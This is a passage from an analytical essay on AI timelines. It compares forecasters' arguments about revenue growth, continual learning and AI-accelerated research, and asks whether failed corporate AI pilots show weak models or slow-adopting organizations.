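People who extrapolate the growth rate assume that each improvement will open up new paid work, as coding agents did, and that AI companies will either solve continual learning or find that they don't need it. In his December essay, Patel assumed that most of the value of knowledge work depended on an ability that existing methods weren't close to producing. If so, revenue could grow quickly while companies automated the work that didn't require that ability, then slow down. He expected growth to speed up again once models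 could learn continually, and described himself as "explosively bullish" in the long term.

The history of AI gives both assumptions some support. Patel lists general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning as abilities that he and others once thought would be enough for AGI. AI companies made great progress on all three, which favours those who expect similar progress on continual learning. But that progress didn't produce AGI. Patel says if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work.

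He concludes from the lack of trillions in revenue that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. That is a sensible correction, but someone who always infers a missing ability from missing revenue will keep saying that AGI isn't here until revenue reaches the trillions, even if revenue is held down by low prices or a shortage of chips.

### Erdil's argument from slowing growth

Erdil shows that a forecaster can also get long timelines from revenue growth. In April 2025 he chose Nvidia's revenue as the best trend to follow, because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to nearly everyone who develops AI. He calculated that if this revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach his $20 trillion threshold in seven or eight years.

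He didn't expect that to happen. Since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. Linear growth would have taken centuries, which he considered much too pessimistic. He also looked at internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After 2000 it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

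Erdil settled on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He based his 2045 median on this path, and he saw a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

Erdil's slowdown has a large effect even when it starts from the much faster growth of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic's $131 billion in revenue kept doubling every six months, roughly as fast as it grew in the third quarter, it would reach $20 trillion in mid-2030. If the first doubling took six months but growth then slowed as Erdil expects, the second would take eight or nine months and the seventh more than four years, so revenue would reach $20 trillion around 2041.

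He has since admitted that AI companies' revenue grew faster than he expected. He once guessed that they might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years, but later thought they would do so by 2028 or 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. They passed $100 billion a year in August 2026.

Erdil's timelines have changed less than AI revenue has. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports his median for full automation as 2040, five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will start improving itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In 2025, Erdil argued that AI research would be nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that even a huge supply of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for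 experiments.

### Patel's forecast and his change of mind

In his December essay, Patel also said he expected that by 2030 models would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He imagined himself saying then that AI still needed further abilities to reach trillions in revenue.

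The revenue will probably arrive early, since Dylan Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel also wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the rate long-timeline forecasters predicted. Revenue then more than quadrupled over the next eleven months, which fits that claim badly, although the models still haven't automated all knowledge work.

When revenue passed $100 billion in August, Patel still held that AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people without continual learning. But on November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was probably at least most of a decade away.

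He attributes the change to three months of debate and to AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, which will produce a great deal of further progress in a single year. As evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, he cites METR, whose researchers spent three months inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their timelines after reading METR's report.

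In December 2025, Patel had rejected this route to AGI. He found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build one that had it. He compared the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs. But he now thinks AI can take over AI research before it can do most other office work. If so, AI companies could be very close to superintelligence while their revenue was still only a hundredth of the world's wages for knowledge work.

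## Whether failed pilots show weak models or slow organizations

A failed pilot can mean that the model couldn't do the work, or that it could but the company failed to use it. Patel holds the first explanation, and AI companies naturally prefer the second. Some forecasters with short timelines think it hardly matters which is right, because they expect the decisive advances to happen inside AI companies, which can use their own models without a pilot.

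If the pilots failed because the models were weak, they roughly indicate how far models were from AGI in 2024 and 2025, and the date of AGI depends on how fast models improve. If they failed because organizations were slow to adapt, AI could reach human ability soon and still take years to affect companies' financial results.

### The newcomer argument

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's reply to the claim that new technologies always spread slowly. Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy right away, and that however they do it, AGI will be able to do the same.

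How long firms should need to make good use of AI depends on what one compares it with. People who compare it with electricity expect decades, while those who compare it with a capable new colleague expect weeks or months. Such a colleague can learn to work in the firm as it is by asking where the files are, finding out who approves what, and noticing which instructions are out of date. On this view, a pilot that fails because nobody integrated the tool is still a sign of a weak model, since a stronger one would have done much of the integrating.

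Patel adds that hiring people is a "lemons market": employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Firms hire people anyway. With AI, they could test one model thoroughly and then run as many copies as they liked.

But skilled immigrants don't always fit in right away. A surgeon who moves from Manila to Chicago usually has to repeat years of training before she can practise independently, even though she is as skilled as she was before the move. Firms and governments have also had generations to prepare for human workers. Contracts, references, insurance and employment law are all designed for people, who can sign for their work and lose their jobs over it. An equally skilled AI agent may not get a login until the security team has decided who is responsible if it leaks a client's files.

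Patel himself has pointed out that employers often say a new hire wasn't very useful for the first few months, so a short pilot of new hires might fail too.

A narrower conclusion still holds, which is that the models of 2025 couldn't replace people without a lot of help. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that, but it doesn't explain why a particular pilot failed, because many pilots never tried to replace anyone. The hypothetical freight company, for example, only wanted a tool to draft its customs declarations.

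Patel's example from robotics is stronger. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice. The hardware must therefore be good enough, and the robots lack software that learns as quickly as the human operator. The comparison works because a person takes the AI's place while the robot stays the same. Office pilots rarely include a comparison like that.

He also suggests that a model can look as good as an ordinary employee and still produce little value, because the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. If so, comparing a model with the median worker will overstate the revenue it can generate, at least until it matches the best workers.

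### What Marcus took from the MIT report

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, also thinks the models are too weak. In August 2025 he wrote in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* that their technical foundation had never been strong enough to support the hype and that he had been warning about their economics since 2023. He thought GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, fell far short of Altman's promises. According to Windows Central's *The AI bubble may be about to pop*, a post he published on August 20 highlighted the MIT report, along with worries about the stock market and the changing mood around AI firms.

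Marcus treated recent events mainly as signs that others were starting to agree with him. He didn't claim to know what would happen next, since share prices depend partly on crowd psychology. A few days later, Lichtenberg (2025) went further in the Fortune article *‘It’s almost tragic’*, presenting the backlash, including the 95% figure, as validating what Marcus had said for years.

The MIT report gave little support to Marcus's view that the models are weak. Failed pilots are evidence of weak models only if the models caused the failures, and the report blamed a "learning gap" instead. Marcus also had separate technical arguments for his view, which the report neither strengthened nor weakened.

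Marcus's economic prediction has fared poorly so far. On August 24, 2026, in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, Marcus (2026) still expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", perhaps suddenly or as a slow fizzle. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate had grown almost sixfold in a year. A collapse could still come, and because Marcus gave no date, it is hard to count his prediction as wrong.

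### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for slow organizations. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and call it "normal" because they expect its effects, though profound, to depend on the same slow human processes that governed earlier technologies.

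In his talk slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to diffusion into four stages. First, researchers develop a capability, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as a code editor with AI. Early adopters learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organizations and laws adapt.

At the freight company, the capability is a model that can read shipping papers, and the product is the vendor's customs tool. Early adoption is the months clerks spend learning which forms they can trust it with. Adaptation, which the company can't complete alone, would mean changing who is liable for a wrong declaration, what the clerks do, and perhaps what the customs authority will accept without a human signature.

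Narayanan also compares AI adoption to electrification. Factories at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came roughly half a century after usable motors appeared, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. Most early electrification pilots could have been counted as failures, but that would have been almost no evidence about the quality of the motors.

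Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect similar delays with AI in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Earlier software has already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up, so AI often improves a step that wasn't holding anything back. Regulation may keep the slow step in place. Some changes also require many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In fields such as law, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many motions, neither is better off, even though both quickly adopted a capable tool.

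Suppose that after AI can do a customs clerk's whole job, vendors take one year to build a good product, companies take three more to learn to rely on it, and firms and governments take another eight to change jobs and rules. If the capability arrives in 2028, the economic effect arrives 12 years later, in 2040. Faster AI research could make both dates earlier, but even a tenfold speedup would not shorten the 12-year delay.

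If organizations are slow to adopt even capable AI, a survey of corporate pilots in 2025 would look equally bleak whether AGI, defined by ability, was three years away or thirty. So people who find Narayanan and Kapoor convincing can't also use failed pilots as evidence that this kind of AGI is far off. They can still expect AGI defined by its economic effects to come late.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that they expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that readers who had warmed to their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing had probably misunderstood it. Marcus had treated the same release as a sign that reality was setting in. The press often groups both positions as "AI scepticism", although Marcus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a disappointing model shows.

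They also deny that AI is spreading unusually fast. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature overnight by adding it to a chatbot they already use, but diffusion depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In a survey, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

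Those figures are old for this field, and revenue from usage billing is harder to dismiss this way because customers who pay by the token are using the model, not just holding an account. Both sides can cite evidence from part of the market. Anthropic's revenue shows very heavy use at a small number of companies, while the Census Bureau's survey still finds no recent AI use at nearly four-fifths of American businesses.

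### Their case since the rise of coding agents

Software is a hard test for the thesis because AI is most capable there and faces few regulations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (June 2026) reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities cross some threshold. They expect most other professions to be better protected than programmers.

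A passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center describes much knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, execution. The outer layers are deciding what to make and delivering it to people who will rely on it, and the passage argues that better capabilities alone won't remove them.

The essay uses jobs as evidence. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box about AI to the notices that employers file before large layoffs. Willison (2026), summarizing the essay, concludes that the data still don't support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment. But layoff notices would miss a company that stopped hiring junior programmers. Layoffs would also be absent if the models were still too weak to do a programmer's whole job.

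A better model might also be able to handle the outer layers. Deciding which of six features is worth building takes judgment, which seems like a capability. Narayanan's answer a month later was partly about what people will choose. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, but that people will keep the "interstitial" tasks, where part of the work is figuring out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns".

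Anyone who makes that prediction concedes a great deal about AI's capability. A forecaster who thinks AI will take over every well-specified task in the economy could easily have short timelines under some definitions of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see weaknesses in the models. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they co-wrote a February paper with others that proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Suppose a tool at the freight company gets 490 of 500 declarations right. If the ten it gets wrong are always the livestock forms, clerks can do those themselves. If the errors could be anywhere, they have to check all 500. If a pilot fails for this reason, the organization is behaving sensibly and the tool is at fault.

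### Amodei's answer to Patel

Patel interviewed Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that the models' capabilities are growing on a fast exponential and that their spread through the economy is following behind on another. Patel objected with the newcomer argument, and Amodei answered that the delays are real and don't come only from the models' limitations. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

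His example was Claude Code. A programmer can install it and start working, so big companies have no technical reason to adopt it later than start-ups. But individuals and young start-ups adopt it many months before, say, a large company that sells food, which has to get the product past its lawyers and its security and compliance staff. The company's leaders also have to understand why they should spend $50 million, persuade managers two levels down, and then plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 programmers.

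This is better evidence for slow organizations than anything in the MIT report, because both kinds of customer get the same product and model. It comes from the person selling the product, but his account of corporate purchasing is easy to believe. However, it explains a delay of only months. Patel was willing to accept "a slight slowdown" but objected to the claim that AGI is basically here and only slow diffusion hides it.

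Amodei said that he doesn't believe that either, and that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. So both men think the models lack something. Patel thinks it is the ability to learn on the job. But Amodei thinks that broad training, plus what a model can learn from a long text it is given, may be enough, and that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without solving continual learning.

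He even said that the models weren't yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen, and that this was holding back deployment. Their score on one benchmark for this skill had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but a pilot that needed an agent to click through an old booking system could still have failed because of this weakness alone.

Before using AI, a customer may have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program. The model can do some of this work, but Amodei argued that someone still has to tell it to. Patel could fairly answer that a good employee would do it without being told.

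AI companies have an obvious reason to blame their customers for slow results, but Anthropic also limited its orders for computing power because it believed customers might be slow. Amodei guessed that AI at the level of a Nobel prizewinner was one or two years away, and that trillions in revenue would follow within another year or two, though he allowed that the revenue could take up to five. Companies have to order data centres a year or two in advance. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it ordered enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion. So he ordered less than his guess about the technology would justify and accepted the risk of turning customers away. Later in the year Anthropic ran short and had to buy capacity on expensive short-term contracts.

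He expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to "bend somewhat" in 2026, but its run rate rose about ninefold in the first ten months, ahead of a tenfold annual pace, despite the slower summer. Such rapid adoption fits his claim that diffusion is fast, but it makes slow organizations a less convincing explanation for failures elsewhere. Once coding agents worked, companies bought them within months, even with the same lawyers and compliance departments. If these companies are taking years to adopt an AI tool for claims handling, the tool may not work as well as coding agents do.

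Perhaps, because programmers can also choose their own tools and test the results automatically, which claims handlers mostly can't.

### AI use inside the laboratories

AI can speed up AI research even if the freight company never adopts it. Short-timeline forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect the decisive step to come when AI automates the work of the companies that make it. Staff at these companies know the models well, have strong incentives to use them, and don't have to wait for a vendor.

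Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, their argument implies that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous round is widely used, because developers need to learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life* also gives the likely reply that some skills, above all coding, can develop in the lab. An AI that became superhuman at coding might also acquire general skills, such as planning, that help it improve quickly in other areas with little feedback.

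Anthropic uses Claude more extensively than any ordinary customer could, with a reported 45-fold rise in code per engineer. In February, Amodei said some of the company's engineers no longer wrote any code. But he estimated that coding models made the company only 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

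Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Amodei himself mentioned, explains how a company's code output can grow 45-fold while its pace less than doubles. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the work of developing a new model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the company works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the company would work only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the company's pace, AI would have to halve the total time, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

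This looks very much like the sandwich that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in a company where procurement and reluctant staff can't be to blame. Even without those obstacles, enormous use of AI produced a moderate gain, which weakens the simplest version of the slow-organizations explanation. The remaining limits are some mixture of things the models can't yet do and things no model could speed up, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

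Patel doubted whether the gains were real. He cited a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were actually about 20% less productive. He also asked why the leading companies kept overtaking one another every few months if AI was speeding up research so much. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that a 5% speed-up had been too small to separate the companies. He expected the advantage to compound gradually.

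A forecaster who expects AI to increasingly speed up its own development will learn little about timelines from corporate pilots. An effect that grows from 5% to 20% in six months could be very large within two years, even if the customs clerks were still checking all 500 declarations. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

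For this group, then, the figure to watch is the overall pace of AI research. A failed pilot at an insurance company is still relevant if it failed because the models can't plan or remember, since AI research requires those abilities too, but not if it failed because the insurer's lawyers took nine months.

### Three hard cases

When the same customs tool, running the same model, succeeds at one freight company and fails at another, the second company may have harder work. It may ship chemicals to 40 countries while the first ships furniture to three, in which case the model was good enough for one job and too weak for the other. Even if the work is identical, the failure can still reflect a weakness in the model. Patel argues that a capable employee can cope with a badly run company, where instructions contradict each other and half the files are in the wrong place. A model that succeeds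 only in well-run companies is less capable than one that also succeeds in badly run ones.

So the case for slow organizations is strongest when a skilled person would have failed there too.

In another case, a pilot stalls for months, then starts to work when the vendor replaces the model. The company hasn't changed, so the old model was apparently too weak. Something similar seems to have happened with coding agents around the end of 2025, when spending rose sharply within a few months after better models came out. Thousands of companies are very unlikely to have reorganized their software teams in those same months by coincidence. The evidence from a single company is less clear, because the clerks had months of practice and someone may have fixed the tool's permissions.

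If a stalled pilot succeeds after a model upgrade, that supports long-timeline forecasters' view that the earlier model was too weak, but it also counts against their timelines. Weak models imply long timelines only if they stay weak, and if the 2025 model failed and the 2026 model works, the missing ability took a year to arrive.

McKinsey's survey results suggest that weak models were not the only obstacle, because the share of respondents who saw an effect on profit stayed flat even though models had improved by 2026. However, it may have been too early for the better models to affect profit.

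The last case is a tool that forgets corrections, one of the main complaints in the MIT report. Patel thinks the ability to remember them is what the models lack. Someone who blames organizations would say the company could have kept a written list of corrections and given it to the tool at the start of every session.

If clerks correct the tool 20 times a day and each correction takes 100 tokens to write down, six months of work produces about 2,500 corrections, or 250,000 tokens. That list would fit in the models Amodei described, which can take in a million tokens. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, reading the whole list would cost $1 each time, before any discount for text the model has already read. That is cheap for a legal contract but too expensive for a routine form at a company that pays $50 a month for each clerk's use of the tool.

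Whether the list would help is less certain. In the interview, Patel said people report that models get worse at using very long texts, which Amodei called an engineering problem. Amodei also said users of Claude Code rarely complain about its lack of experience at their company, because it can read the codebase. Patel thought this was peculiar to programming, where most of what a new employee needs to learn is already written down. A clerk can write down that a certain customer's invoices always leave out the port of origin, but the biologist at Patel's dinner may not be able to explain in writing how she recognizes a macrophage, in which case a better list wouldn't solve the problem for her work.

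The company can test this by giving the tool the list. If the tool then makes far fewer mistakes, the problem was the company's record-keeping. If it repeats mistakes that are on the list, the model is too weak. If nobody can write the list, Patel has found work that needs a model that learns.

### What data would separate the two explanations

An experiment could settle much of this by changing the model and the organization separately. Researchers would take 400 companies with similar work and assign them at random to four equal groups. Two groups would get last year's model and two the newest. Within each pair, one group would keep its way of working and the other would redesign it, with help. These invented results show how many of the 100 companies in each group might succeed under different explanations:

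| Group | Weak models were the obstacle | Slow organizations were the obstacle | Both were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old way of working | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New model, old way of working | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Old model, new way of working | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| New model, new way of working | 55 | 55 | 60 |

In the last column, as with the electric motor, neither change does much alone, and people who saw only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion from it. This result would also make the debate harder to settle, since both camps could claim the success.

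A fifth group would test the newcomer argument directly. The researchers would give skilled human contractors the same login, files and written instructions as the AI, but wouldn't let them ask employees questions. If the contractors also failed, the companies hadn't provided what anyone would need to do the job, but if they succeeded where the AI failed, the weakness was in the model.

The surveys by Project NANDA, McKinsey, PwC and S&P Global can't show whether pilots failed because of weak models or slow organizations. Managers reported how things had turned out after their companies had chosen both a tool and a way of using it. Project NANDA did ask what had got in the way, but the answers gave some support to both explanations. The experiment with programmers that Patel cited comes closer because it compared work with and without AI, but it didn't compare teams that had reorganized around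 the tool with teams that hadn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor have called for measurements that test competing explanations, and complain that people put far more energy into prediction. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which currently runs benchmarks on AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think agents must reach that threshold to have large effects, but that reaching it isn't always enough. If agents crossed the threshold for insurance claims and insurers still gained nothing for years, that would be good evidence that slow organizations were the obstacle. If the gains followed within months, as they seem to have done in coding, that would count against this explanation.

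AI companies may already hold some of the best data on this question. Their customers switch to new models quickly but can't rewrite their approval processes within a week of a release. If use rose suddenly that week among customers whose projects had stalled, the rise would mostly be due to the new model. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare use before and after a release separately for programmers, lawyers and claims handlers, and publish the results without naming customers.
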